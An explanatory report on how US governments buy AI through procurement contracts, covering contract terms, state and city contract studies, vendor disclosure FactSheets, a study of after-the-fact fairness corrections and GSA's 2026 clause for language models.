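# Procurement contracts and consultancies in the governance of government AI

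## How governments buy AI and who sets the terms

Public procurement is the rules and steps a public body follows to buy goods, services or software. Governments get most of their AI this way. The US senator Gary Peters said in 2023 that federal agencies had bought more than half of their AI tools from commercial vendors. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, cite that figure and note that scholars put the share higher in states and cities, which have fewer people able to build such systems. The term AI is broad in this field. Johnson and her co-authors use a definition that covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, which includes simple statistical models that produce fraud scores as well as chatbots.

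Firms play several roles in government AI purchases. The vendor supplies the product. A prime contractor signs with the government and answers for its subcontractors. An integrator assembles, configures and runs a system from other firms' products, and a consultancy sells advice, design, review or staff. One company may hold more than one of these roles, sometimes on the same project. Where no statute settles the matter, the contract often determines what the agency may do with the system, who may inspect it, who must report faults and who pays for harm.

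### One purchase, from need to renewal

Suppose a benefits agency wants software that scores claims for fraud risk, so that investigators open the highest-scoring files first.

The agency begins by defining the need, and that description already contains policy. If the agency handles 100,000 claims a year, the software flags the top 5 percent, and one flag in four turns out to be fraud, investigators will open files on 3,750 honest people. A stricter cut-off would spare most of them but miss more fraud. Someone has to choose the cut-off and decide whether an honest mistake on a form counts as fraud. Programme staff usually write the first description, but outsiders can influence it early. Some of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied paid consultants such as Gartner for market research and strategic advice, and vendors' sales demonstrations shaped officials' ideas of what AI could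 do. A consultancy that drafts the requirement can, without bad intent, write it around the products it knows.

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, requires US federal agencies buying AI to convene a team from several specialisms and judge early whether the system is likely to be "high-impact". A system is high-impact if its output would be the main basis for decisions with serious effects on people, such as their access to public services. High-impact systems need an impact assessment and minimum risk practices, so neither is required if the agency wrongly leaves off the label. According to Washington Technology's opinion article *Disclosure for thee but not for me* (2026), the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs found that the department had not given its chat tool this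 label because its leaders likened the tool to a search engine.

The next step is the tender, the published invitation to bid. Procurement staff start from a template, and programme staff, or a consultancy working for them, fill in the technical requirements. Some cities now add questions from the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments. The coalition's AI FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions for vendors on topics such as training data and test conditions. Federal agencies should also include terms that make it easier to leave the supplier.

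Bid scoring is fairly mechanical. A procurement specialist showed the researchers a past IT purchase in which ten city employees each gave every bidder between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. The evaluators then met to compare scores and pick three bidders for a live demonstration. Such a process checks whether a fraud score finds fraud only if the agency adds that test. The cities' ordinary IT reviews covered security, ease of use and compatibility, and rested on the assumption that software does what its programmers intended. Officials who asked for performance figures could still have trouble judging them. One privacy specialist wondered how her team could know whether a vendor's R-squared, a measure of how well a model's predictions fit the data, was good. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) reports the same difficulty with vendors' answers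 to the FactSheet. An agency without statisticians may hire a consultancy to read the bids, which gives that firm a say in who wins. OMB tells federal agencies to test the offered systems themselves as far as practicable.

When an agency awards a contract, it settles the terms with the winner, and most of the wording comes from standard agreements that each side's lawyers wrote beforehand. All seven cities had a standard IT agreement covering matters like data security and ownership. Whose terms prevail depends largely on the buying route. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, describes the main federal routes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). When an agency buys a commercial product on commercial terms, the vendor's standard conditions are the starting point. If it orders from the Schedule,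 a catalogue of agreements that the General Services Administration (GSA) has negotiated in advance, it inherits GSA's terms and can change little. If the AI comes as an upgrade to office software that the agency already licenses, the agency has to reopen the whole licence to get new terms. A fully negotiated procurement gives the agency the most room to negotiate, but it is slow, and agencies often avoid it for AI. Defence bodies can also use "other transactions", agreements outside the main federal rulebook whose terms the parties negotiate themselves.

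The long phase of contract management then begins. An integrator often runs the system day to day and knows it better than the client does. Under the OMB memorandum, federal contracts must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for instance every quarter, using test data that the vendor cannot see. City practice fell well short of this, and vendors often supplied no performance evaluations after deployment. One city with a gunshot-detection system had to create its own measures. Seven of the 19 employees in the study thought monitoring was the vendor's job. Vendors also added AI features to products already under contract, and some refused to let the city opt out.

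At renewal, the agency can extend, renegotiate or leave. Leaving may be difficult because its data may be in the vendor's format and its investigators may know no other tool, a dependence known as lock-in. Several city employees regretted terms they had agreed to before any harm came to light. The OMB memorandum, issued in April 2025, applies to older federal contracts when agencies exercise a renewal option more than 180 days after its issue.

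### The contract parts that disputes turn on

| Part | Plain meaning | In the fraud-score purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The description of what the supplier must deliver | The score's purpose, the accuracy it must reach, the claims it covers |
| Usage policy | The vendor's own rules on what its model may do for customers | A ban on stopping payments without human review |
| Audit right | A right to inspect the supplier's records, system or tests | Access to test results broken down by age or sex |
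| Incident notice | A duty to tell the buyer about a fault or breach, usually within a set time | A warning that an update has changed the scores |
| Indemnity | A promise to cover the other party's losses from specified claims | The vendor covers lawsuits over bias |
| Liability cap | The most that a party can have to pay under the contract | One year's fees |
| Change order | A paid amendment that adds to or alters the agreed work | A fee for removing a variable from the model |
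| Break clause | A right to end the contract early at a set date | An exit after year two |
| Flow-down | A duty that the prime contractor must also impose on its subcontractors | The model developer must keep logs too |

One of these terms can cancel out another. Suppose a tool costs $2 million a year, the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, and claimants whom the tool wrongly flagged win $15 million from the agency. Even if the vendor agreed to indemnify the agency, it pays only $2 million unless the indemnity is exempt from the cap, and the public pays the other $13 million. An audit right is little use if nobody at the agency can understand what it receives, and neither is a break clause if no replacement exists. Minor terms can matter too, as one city learned when it could not reach its vendor and found that the contract allowed it five support calls.

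A specification can also list what the buyer must never do. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) and *The urban right to AI* (2026) both treat the contract as the point where power over a system is transferred. *The urban right to AI* recommends that cities write forbidden uses into the contract, such as using an evaluation tool to punish without due process. A benefits agency's contract could, for example, prohibit the reuse of fraud scores in immigration checks.

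### A right against one firm may not reach the next

Suppose an agency's prime contractor rents the model from a large developer. The agency has a contract with the prime contractor, which has a separate contract with the developer. Each contract binds only the parties that signed it.

When a claimant complains, the agency can use its audit right to see the prime contractor's files, which hold the configuration and the scores. The developer holds the training data and the record of model updates, and it has made no commitment to the agency. The prime contractor can pass the request on, but it will not get those records if its own agreement with the developer gives it no right to them. The agency can then withhold money from the prime contractor or end the contract, but it still won't have the developer's records.

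The usual remedy is a flow-down clause, which requires the prime contractor to pass its duties on to its suppliers. This works only if the contractor has enough bargaining power to impose them. The law firm Baker Botts gives an example in its analysis of a clause that GSA has proposed for AI contracts. A 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs would have to answer for its AI provider's compliance. But the company cannot see or control what the provider does, and its agreement with the provider is a set of click-through terms that it cannot negotiate.

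Gaps in the chain of contracts affect the developer too. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026) points out that when a model reaches the government through an integrator's platform, the developer's own agreement with the government may not fully determine how officials use it. The developer's usage policy can fail to reach those officials, just as the government's audit rights can fail to reach the developer.

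### Buying as policymaking

The idea that government purchases of AI make policy owes much to two law articles. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) opens with a Wisconsin criminal case in which a court sentenced a man named Loomis with the help of COMPAS, commercial software that estimates the risk of reoffending. The software took account of gender, but nobody in the litigation could establish how. When the case reached the US Supreme Court, the government's lawyer conceded that the use of gender raised a serious constitutional question, but argued against hearing the case because it was unclear how the software used it. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that the state had ever deliberated about the use of gender, and it seems to have left the choice to the vendor.

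Mulligan and Bamberger argue that the designers of a machine-learning system determine how the state treats people, just as a written rule would, when they choose what to predict, which data to learn from, and how to weigh false alarms against misses. If an agency made these choices by rule, American administrative law would require it to give reasons, and courts could strike down an "arbitrary and capricious" decision. Choices made through purchasing are largely exempt from these requirements. Purchasing law protects price, competition and fairness among bidders, and generally only a losing bidder may challenge the result. Agencies therefore make policy, often without knowing it, through a process that wasn't designed for that purpose. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who filed open-records requests about six algorithmic programs with 42 agencies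 in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, could supply both the algorithm and substantial detail about its development.

Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to bring such design choices under administrative law, with expert advice, impact assessments and opportunities for the public to contest them. They want this only for systems that embed policy.

Coglianese and Lampmann (2021), in *Contracting for Algorithmic Accountability*, start from the same dependence on vendors but are more hopeful. They argue that officials can write better contract terms without waiting for a legislature, and can fit them to each use. A contract can require the vendor to disclose the algorithm's goal and validation results, accept audits once or twice a year, and report security breaches. These terms also protect the agency. The Houston school district used a private firm's algorithm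 in deciding which teachers to dismiss. When the teachers' union sued, the firm's claim of trade secrecy left the district unable to explain the scores, and the court let the case go forward to a jury.

They also hope that public buyers will influence the wider market. Their evidence comes from construction. In Californian cities that required public buildings to meet LEED, a voluntary energy-efficiency standard, more private builders met it too. The analogy is only partly reassuring because LEED gave builders one agreed standard, whereas city officials in 2024 still wished that a third party would certify AI systems for them.

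### Why a contract cannot stand in for a law

Tillipman, writing about military AI, states the general objection to governing by contract most sharply. Two parties negotiate a contract, often in private, and it binds only them. It lacks the public deliberation and durability of a statute. Enforcement usually comes late, because a contractor that objects to the government's conduct must typically keep working and seek money afterwards. Another article in Lawfare argues that only legislation creates limits that survive a change of supplier or president. Sanchez-Graells, in *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence*, calls the British government's approach "regulation by contract" and judges it plausible but wrong.

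In the case of the fraud score, the objection applies most strongly to the claimant. She did not sign the contract, will probably never see it, and generally cannot enforce its audit right or accuracy target. If the agency decides not to use its rights, usually nobody else enforces them.

The ways governments buy AI also limit their power to set terms. According to an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, commercial buying rules are poorly suited to making vendors disclose training data, model weights or audit logs, so an agency that uses AI to write regulations generally cannot buy the model under those rules and still meet its duties under administrative law. Negotiation has not solved the problem. Vendors refused cities' requests for accuracy figures by demographic group, and refused to say whether they would train on city data. In some cities the AI reviewers lacked the authority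 to stop a purchase, and it went ahead anyway.

Coglianese and Lampmann could answer that they offered contracts only as a starting point, and that laws face obstacles too. In 2017 a New York City councillor proposed that every vendor of an algorithm to the city publish its source code. Companies, security experts and the mayor's office objected, and the city ended up with a task force. In the best example of a buyer getting its way, an IT director refused a product because the vendor called basic performance information proprietary. That example supports the critics as much as the optimists, because her leverage came from a city policy that made AI review compulsory.

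### How the terms stay out of sight

Much of the secrecy around government AI contracts is unintentional. Contracts are public records in principle, but a citizen who requests one may receive a heavily redacted copy. Brauneis and Goodman suggest that agencies can reduce redaction by requiring vendors to mark the exact passages they consider secret. Trade-secrecy claims also block access to information that was never in the contract, such as the weight a model gives to each factor. Coglianese and Lampmann argue that a model's goal and test results should not normally count as trade secrets, since neither reveals how the vendor built the model.

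If an agency accepted a vendor's standard terms, there may be no memo or minute that explains a given clause, because no official chose it. The contracts that officials do write may also contain little to disclose. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) reports that state and local AI contracts overwhelmingly lack terms on transparency, fairness and accountability.

The largest gap is AI purchases that no one reviews. Cities let staff use a purchasing card below a certain price, on the assumption that expensive projects are the risky ones. That assumption doesn't hold for AI, which can be risky even when it is inexpensive. One city's generative-AI pilot cost $5. Other tools are free or donated, such as the predictive-policing software that Palantir, the data-analysis company, gave to New Orleans. Cities also "piggyback" on contracts that other governments have already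 signed, often without renegotiating them. Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches cities in ways like these, while most reform proposals deal with formal tenders. The federal rules have a similar gap because the OMB memorandum exempts common commercial products, such as word processors, that have AI embedded in them.

### Four questions for any purchase

The record of a particular system becomes easier to read with four questions in hand.

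A contractual audit right only partly determines who can inspect a government AI system. *Fairness Theatre* notes that technical complexity and restricted access often make such rights ineffective in practice. Some outsiders, such as public audit offices, have access under statute instead.

A vendor with a duty to report incidents may notice a fault in a government AI system, but a caseworker, a journalist or a claimant who receives an incorrect letter may equally be the one who notices it.

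The agency may not be able to change or stop the system on its own. It may have a break clause, while the integrator employs the only staff who know how to switch the system off without halting payments.

Who paid the damages and refunds, who paid for repairs made under contract change orders, and what did people whose files were flagged lose while they waited?

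## What state and city contracts in the United States say about AI

A right to inspect an AI system, or a duty to report its faults, helps an agency only if it is in the contract. Kim and Kesari counted how often states include such terms in 215 AI contracts from Utah, California and Florida. They sorted the contracts' 3,771 provisions by subject and found that about 77 percent were boilerplate, the standard wording that lawyers reuse from one purchase to the next.

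| Kind of provision | Share of all provisions | Approximate number | Average per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | 77% | 2,900 | 13.5 |
| Transparency (audit rights, reporting duties) | 5.3% | 200 | 0.9 |
| Cybersecurity (encryption, breach notices) | 3.0% | 113 | 0.5 |
| Fairness and accountability (bias testing, bans on discrimination) | 2.4% | 90 | 0.4 |

The last two columns are arithmetic on the published shares. Kim and Kesari do not break down the remaining 12 percent or so.

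The averages make the typical contract look better than it is. The 215 contracts had only about 90 fairness and accountability provisions in total, so even if no contract had more than one, about 125 had none. The real number is probably higher, because an agency that asks for bias testing will often ask for another such provision in the same contract.

The count also gives weak and strong provisions the same weight. Audit rights count as transparency, but an audit right may cover the vendor's accounts but not its model. Fergusson (2023) gives the example of Michigan in *Outsourced & Automated*, a report for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington. Michigan could audit its contractor's finances and data security, but neither right exposed the false fraud findings that the state's unemployment system was producing.

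Kim and Kesari describe the research as ongoing, and the 215 contracts are at most about a fifth of the more than 1,000 AI contracts they found in the three states. The exact shares may change, but fairness terms would turn out to be common only if the remaining contracts were very different.

### Liability in the boilerplate

Kim and Kesari count indemnities as boilerplate, along with clauses that excuse a party after a natural disaster, and lawyers tend to treat them that way too. But an indemnity determines who pays when a faulty system harms people, so the parties often settle that question in wording that few people read. A procurement specialist in one of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied did negotiate these clauses with AI vendors, and described the issue as whether the vendor would cover the city "if we get sued for bias". An indemnity copied from an office-software contract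 might cover copyright claims but not discrimination claims, and the city might not notice until somebody sued.

Fergusson reprints several other unremarkable clauses that matter just as much. The agreement that covers the chatbot company Aisera lets the vendor look at an agency's data only in four situations, such as fixing a technical fault or answering a written request. But it does not clearly cover who owns or may reuse the new data that AI systems generate about people, such as a prediction that a claimant will commit fraud. Illinois's contract with Thomson Reuters is broader. It gives the state ownership of everything the vendor creates under the contract, including data, which appears to cover predictions too, according to Fergusson.

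Pricing terms can also limit what outsiders see. The District of Columbia's housing authority pays RentGrow, a tenant-screening company, per search: $18 for a national criminal-records check, $5 for a credit check, $3 for past disputes with landlords and $1 for rental payment history. The contract has no total price, so the public cannot easily find out what the authority spends. The authority receives only the finished reports, not the software, so it could not easily investigate possible bias in them.

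Arizona requires Accenture, the firm that maintains its benefits system, to run the system in the state's own cloud account and help train state staff. Fergusson prefers this model because officials who operate a system themselves can learn enough to audit it.

### One state negotiates and dozens adopt

Many agencies get their contract wording from another state. In cooperative purchasing, a lead state runs the competition and negotiates the terms, and other governments then buy on those terms without repeating the work. The National Association of State Procurement Officials (NASPO) organises much of this through its ValuePoint programme.

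Utah leads NASPO's *Cloud Solutions* portfolio, whose page lists 51 suppliers, including Deloitte, Accenture and IBM. Each supplier has a master agreement. A state that wants to use an agreement signs a participating addendum, which sets out the state's own terms and names the bodies that may buy, for example state agencies only, or cities and universities as well. An agency can then place an order under its own purchasing rules.

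NASPO encourages states to read each master agreement before they sign, since the terms may differ between suppliers. Every state can use the addendum to demand terms such as a right to test the model. But states have to ask for such terms, and the cities in the interview study often adopted other governments' contracts unchanged.

Some of the 51 suppliers are resellers. States can get FraudCaster, a fraud-detection product owned by Thomson Reuters, through Carahsoft, SHI or Quest Media & Supplies. The reseller that signs the agreement did not build the model, so the agency faces the gap in the chain of contracts from the start.

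EPIC's list of state AI contracts gives some idea of how widespread cooperative purchasing is. EPIC sent records requests to agencies in 27 states and the District of Columbia and searched contract databases in all 50 states. Of the 47 agencies named in its report, 21 supplied no relevant documents, so EPIC relied heavily on the databases. It found 621 contracts for AI or automated decision systems. Kim and Kesari analysed the list and found that more than four in five of the contracts came through NASPO ValuePoint. The average contract ran for seven years.

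Many entries on EPIC's list are offers that a state could take up, with no sign that it did. For example, the list has Aisera's chatbot under Alaska, Arizona and California, each time with the same estimated price of $2,372,080 and with Utah's purchasing division as the agency. So the 621 contracts did not come from 621 separate negotiations, and the four-in-five share and the seven-year average probably count some of the same Utah agreements many times. A place in the portfolio does not guarantee sales either. In July 2024 NASPO removed ten suppliers, including Cisco and Capgemini, because nobody was using their agreements.

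EPIC's total of about $720 million is even less certain, because it assumes that each participating state bought each vendor's full range of products. The web page for EPIC's *Outsourced & Automated* rightly calls the sum a "total possible market reach", but the report's appendix presents it as money that agencies paid. The Arizona entries also appear to list one Accenture maintenance contract twice, at $121,341,615 each time. If EPIC counted both, the duplicate makes up about a sixth of the total.

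Even with those corrections, the repeated entries support the main point that one negotiation can set the terms for dozens of states. Fergusson argues that agencies cannot oversee AI properly through shared agreements, and wants them to hold their own competitions and write their own protective terms. Kim and Kesari accept that a gap in the first contract spreads to everyone who adopts it, but argue that a good clause would spread the same way. Small governments that could never negotiate such a clause alone would then get it cheaply. Kim and Kesari propose that NASPO bring several states together to write model clauses within 12 months.

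The group could build on IEEE 3119-2025, a standard for buying AI published by the engineers' association IEEE. It covers defining the problem, running the tender, evaluating vendors and monitoring the contract. Kim and Kesari also point to Canada's impact assessment and the EU's model clauses as templates. At a minimum, they want terms on data retention, bias testing, explanations for high-risk decisions, notice of breaches and performance targets the vendor must meet for renewal.

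Their plan looks the more practical of the two, since states turned to cooperative purchasing because they lack the staff to negotiate separately. But it depends on the lead state. Utah started many of the NASPO agreements and supplied part of the three-state sample, so the scarcity of fairness terms in that sample probably extends well beyond three states. If a typical agreement lasts seven years, a clause left out in 2026 could stay missing until 2033.

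### San José's review and the coalition behind the FactSheet

In San José, California, the city's Digital Privacy Office judges how risky an AI system is before a department can buy it. The office approves low-risk requests immediately. For high-risk systems, it carries out an impact assessment and requires the vendor to complete an AI FactSheet. The cybersecurity and privacy teams then review the documents, and testing and monitoring follow.

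The office is part of the city's IT department and has no budget line of its own. Kim and Kesari take this as evidence that other governments could copy it with existing staff. Much depends on the first judgement, as it does with the federal "high-impact" label.

San José also launched the GovAI Coalition in 2023. In April 2026 the city council approved turning it into an independent nonprofit, and by June the coalition had more than 3,000 members from 900 government agencies. Vendors may not sit on its procurement committee, but more than 50 take part in other activities.

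Besides the FactSheet, the coalition publishes a Vendor Agreement, an addendum that a city can attach to a contract. It requires the vendor to have a plan for AI incidents, to fix them, and to give the city a way to monitor and audit performance. The three-state sample mostly lacks these terms. Most of the cities that Johnson and her co-authors interviewed planned to use only the items they cared about most.

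The FactSheet exists because vendors tend not to volunteer information. One city bought a chatbot service without ever discussing with the vendor the risk that the chatbot would give residents wrong answers. Knowing a product's weaknesses can change how a city uses it. When a vendor explained where its autonomous drones performed poorly, the city wrote rules to keep them out of those places.

Kim and Kesari want states to require the sheet, which they compare to a nutrition label, before awarding or renewing any AI contract. Vendors would have to update it whenever they retrained the model or its use changed, but whether it protected anyone would depend on what they wrote in it.

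### What vendors write on the FactSheet

For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, a team based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University analysed 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted to the coalition by October 2025. Two of the researchers scored each sheet with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. The rubric gives one point for minimal disclosure, two for partial and three for substantive. The team also interviewed nine people on the vendors' side and ten in government.

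Vendors did best at explaining what their tools are for, but even there only 16 of the 39 sheets earned three points. On training data, 22 sheets earned one point. One vendor wrote that it collected its dataset "with proprietary methods", and another that it used "tens of thousands of images", without saying what they showed. Ten earned two, typically because the vendor named a type of data, such as old permit files from cities, but not the cities that supplied it.

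Twenty-one sheets gave no performance results, though 18 of them mentioned a performance measure. Vendors that did give numbers had tested on their own data, and a sheet might report 90 percent accuracy in "internal testing" without describing the test. No vendor reported results on a public dataset. A few answered the performance question with a sales argument, such as a 70 to 90 percent cut in the time it takes to write a report. A city cannot use these answers to compare two products.

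The interviews suggest that evasion is only part of the reason. Vendors assume that anything they send to a government will become a public record, and that competitors will read it. Small firms in particular regard their prompts and fine-tuning methods as their main advantage. The coalition publishes many of the sheets in a searchable registry, so vendors treat them as advertising; one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its sheet. Many vendors also build on a large developer's model, such as GPT-4, and cannot fully answer the training-data question because they do not know what data that developer used.

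Government readers also differed in what they wanted to know. One finance specialist did not care how the AI worked as long as it solved the problem, while another official always thought about training data because of the risk to women and people of color. The coalition checks the sheets mainly for completeness.

The researchers therefore advise the coalition not to certify products based on FactSheets alone, and advise cities not to base a technical evaluation on them. They see the sheet as a way to start a conversation with the vendor. If a vendor writes that a "mandatory human review process" takes care of bias, the city can ask who does the reviewing and what they look for. One privacy specialist got a flawed but honest answer because the vendor trusted that the city wasn't trying to trap it.

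The sample is small compared with the hundreds of vendors that use the FactSheet, and the vendors in it chose to submit one, often because they needed it to join the coalition. The researchers also volunteered in the coalition, though this doesn't seem to have made their findings less critical.

Kim and Kesari propose requiring a FactSheet before a city signs a contract, which would fix one weakness by letting the city refuse a vendor that leaves half of the sheet blank. The requirement would not help when a vendor does not know how its supplier trained the model, and the sheet would be just as open to public-records requests. Their accompanying rule, "no test, no renewal", fits the evidence better because a city can run a test without relying on the vendor's account.

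### The purchases that skip the review

Contract clauses, risk tiers and FactSheets work only if somebody in authority hears about the purchase. Many cheap, free or piggybacked purchases never reach such a person. The interviews by Johnson and colleagues also show how much the outcome depends on each city's existing rules.

In one city, departments such as the police and the public schools did not have to consult the IT department before buying technology. An IT director there knew little about purchases below a threshold in the tens of thousands of dollars. The director recalled an employee who used a free transcription tool that collected data without a proper way to obtain consent. Such a tool could send residents' information to its vendor, which might use it to improve its models.

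Two other cities had closed much of this gap. One sent everything involving a company, including donations, through central review, reasoning that a gift still comes with a scope of work and a contract. The other built its AI review into the online system staff already used for purchases, and an analyst there was fairly confident of catching any AI system that came through it. Only three of the seven cities had any separate AI review.

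Central review has less effect on AI that is added to software a city already has. Six of the 19 interviewees described trouble switching off AI features that a vendor had built into products their city could not do without, such as office suites. One city stopped paying for Zoom, the video-meeting service, because officials were uncomfortable with its AI notetaker, but a city can hardly drop the system that holds its email and documents.

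The researchers recruited the cities through professional contacts, and large cities are over-represented. They did the interviews between December 2023 and June 2024, when far fewer officials had AI tools at work than now, so the number of unreviewed purchases has probably grown.

This also affects the three-state count, because Kim and Kesari could count provisions only in purchases that produced a contract. A city employee who clicks "accept" on a $20 subscription agrees to the vendor's terms, and no official has a chance to add others. The average of 0.4 fairness provisions therefore describes only purchases that went through some formal process.

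### What a buyer can repair afterwards

Officials who discover after signing a contract that a tool treats some groups worse than others usually cannot open or retrain the vendor's model. They can change how they use its scores, for instance by setting a different cut-off for one group. Computer scientists have published many such corrections, and *Fairness Theatre*, a paper by researchers at the University of Toronto and the Georgia Institute of Technology, tests six of them. The paper studies a public college in Ontario, Canada, but an American agency with a closed product faces the same restrictions.

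The college used an early warning system, software that predicts which new students will not finish their programmes so that advisers can contact them. It had bought a platform that chose the algorithm automatically, and its staff could see little of that process and could not change the result. The researchers could not experiment on the working system, so they built a replica from the records of 168,550 students. They then treated the replica as if a vendor had locked it, applied each correction, and measured the results on 42,138 students whose records they had held back.

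Arithmetic limits what any such correction can do. If 80 of every 100 students in one group finish, and 60 of every 100 in another, a perfect predictor would flag 20 students in the first group and 40 in the second. If the college instead flags 30 in each, it must flag ten students in the first group who would have finished and miss ten in the second who will not. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved more generally that when groups succeed at different rates, an imperfect predictor cannot meet three common standards of fairness at the same time. Correcting the scores mostly determines which students the errors affect.

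The researchers found that one method gave every group nearly the same rate of predicted success by flagging about half of all students. At that rate, in a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, each adviser would have 100 flagged students to contact in the first weeks of term, and advisers could no longer use the flag to decide whom to see first.

Another method nearly removed the gap between men and women in how reliably the system recognised students who would finish, but it did so by marking far more students as on track, including many who weren't. Among students who did not finish, the share wrongly marked as on track rose from 56 to 84 percent for women and from 41 to 73 percent for men. The system would not have alerted advisers to those students. A manager who looked only at the fairness measure would have seen an improvement, a kind of result the researchers call "fairness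 theatre".

Two methods that treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one widened the gap they were supposed to close. International students were the smaller group at the college, but the system already predicted success for 92 percent of them, compared with 76 percent of domestic students. One method changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and the share of struggling international students whom the system missed rose from 56 to 77 percent.

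The researchers then set both methods to favour the group with the lower rate of predicted success. One cut the gap from 16 points to about 9 but missed more struggling domestic students, and the other changed nothing.

The exact figures come from one replica of the vendor's model at one college, and the researchers could not check how closely the replica matched the original. The college's records count students who transfer as failures, which makes every error rate less reliable. The conflict between fairness standards would appear in any system whose groups have different success rates, but the restrictions come from the purchase.

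A contract that required only equal rates between groups would not have prevented any of this, because a vendor could meet the target with the method that hid struggling students from their advisers. The researchers want contracts to require vendors to disclose who is in the training data and how they chose the model's inputs, and to require regular audits whose results the college sees. An agency has to ask for those terms before it signs, because the vendor has little reason to agree to them afterward.

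## The US federal contract clause for language models

The federal government is developing a standard clause that many agencies can use without negotiating their own, similar to what Kim and Kesari propose for the states. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the Schedule, spent much of 2026 drafting it. The clause covers large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It is numbered GSAR 552.239-7001, after the GSA Acquisition Regulation, the agency's supplement to the main federal purchasing rules. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, GSA intends to use the clause in several government-wide contracts, including the Schedule. Those contracts carry tens of billions of dollars of purchases a year, and other agencies will probably copy the wording, as Tillipman (2026) argues in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA’s Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*.

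### Three texts in seven months

GSA published the first draft of the clause on 6 March 2026 and planned to add it to the Schedule through Refresh 31, a periodic update of the Schedule's terms. GSA gave companies 14 days to comment, then extended the deadline to 3 April. GSA promised to consider the comments but not to answer them formally. After industry objected, it held the clause back. *GSA MAS Refresh 32*, a page by the consultancy Federal Schedules, reports that Refresh 32 also went out without the clause on 4 June.

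GSA published a rewritten draft on 17 June in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, with comments due by 3 August. In the notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), the agency left open whether it would proceed with a "deviation and/or formal rulemaking". It later chose to start with the deviation. The final text appeared on 28 September and took effect on 19 October (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

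A class deviation is an agency's standing instruction to its buyers to depart from the published regulation in a whole class of contracts. Jeffrey Koses (2026), GSA's senior procurement executive, set out how GSA's deviations work in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, a memorandum that GSA keeps updating. GSA staff must follow the deviation text instead of the codified regulation. They may use it at once and must use it from the listed date. It stays in force until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation. GSA is rebuilding its whole acquisition regulation this way, issuing deviations first, and plans a formal rulemaking with public comment later.

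The deviation can bind companies before any rulemaking because it applies to them only through contracts. GSA's buyers must put the clause into new contracts, and a company takes on the duties when it signs. Buyers can choose whether to add the clause to an existing contract, but GSA's rules allow this only with "appropriate consideration", meaning the company must get something of value in return. A company can refuse to sign, but it has little real choice if most of its federal sales run through GSA.

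Under 41 U.S.C. 1707, a purchasing policy with significant effects outside the agency generally can't take effect until 60 days after the agency publishes it for comment. Baker Botts thought the 14-day comment period GSA first offered in March might support a court challenge. The later process looks harder to challenge because GSA published the June draft 124 days before the effective date. A challenger could still object to wording in the final text that nobody had a chance to comment on.

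Companies already on the Schedule will be asked to accept the clause when GSA issues a refresh that contains it. GSA scheduled Refresh 34 for 6 November and intended to include the clause, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. Those companies may not yet be working under the clause if GSA missed that date, and its earlier plan for Refresh 31 had slipped. In March, GSA planned to give them 60 days to accept the new terms or lose their place on the Schedule. If that period ran from 6 November, it would end on 5 January 2027.

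### The White House memoranda behind the clause

The policy behind the clause comes from two OMB memoranda. M-25-22, issued in April 2025, requires federal agencies to secure regular testing rights and directs them to put certain terms into AI contracts. Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) names it as the basis of the March draft. M-26-04, issued in December 2025, concerns "unbiased AI principles" and follows an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". In it, OMB declares compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment", wording that can expose a company to fraud claims.

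Both memoranda were in force when GSA published its first draft. Because they are White House instructions to agencies, OMB can rewrite or withdraw them without Congress. But a company that had already signed a contract containing the clause would still have to comply with it until the parties amended the contract.

### What GSA kept and what it dropped

| Term | Draft of 6 March | By October |
|---|---|---|
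| Scope | AI that the agency buys, and AI the contractor uses to do the work | Language models that are a material feature of the purchase and handle government data |
| Licence | Use for "any lawful Government purpose" | GSA pulled back from this in June |
| Precedence | Clause overrides conflicting vendor terms | Kept, and covers click-through terms |
| Foreign components | "only American AI Systems" | Rules on origin and foreign control, with exceptions for some open models |
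| Ideological neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to build a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Government testing | Automated tests at any time | Automated tests kept |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes performance issues | "at any time" |
| Notice of model changes | Seven days | Seven days |
| 72-hour notice | For security incidents | For material violations of the clause |
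| Flow-down | Contractor answers for every service provider | Covers subcontractors that handle government data |
| Decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, without a cap | At most 25% of the affected order |

The March text, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government an irrevocable licence for the length of the contract and provided that a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of a vendor's discretionary policies. This was an any-lawful-use term, and GSA proposed it in the same week that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for rejecting one. GSA added that vendors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, so the term was aimed at the standing instructions, filters and use restrictions that vendors add around the model.

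Baker Botts saw a contradiction between the draft's duty not to refuse and its duty to answer truthfully. Suppose a vendor has blocked questions about drug doses after finding that its model gets them wrong. Lifting the block would break the duty to be truthful, and keeping it would break the duty not to refuse. The draft also required the contractor to report changes that weakened safety guardrails, even though the draft itself overrode some of those guardrails.

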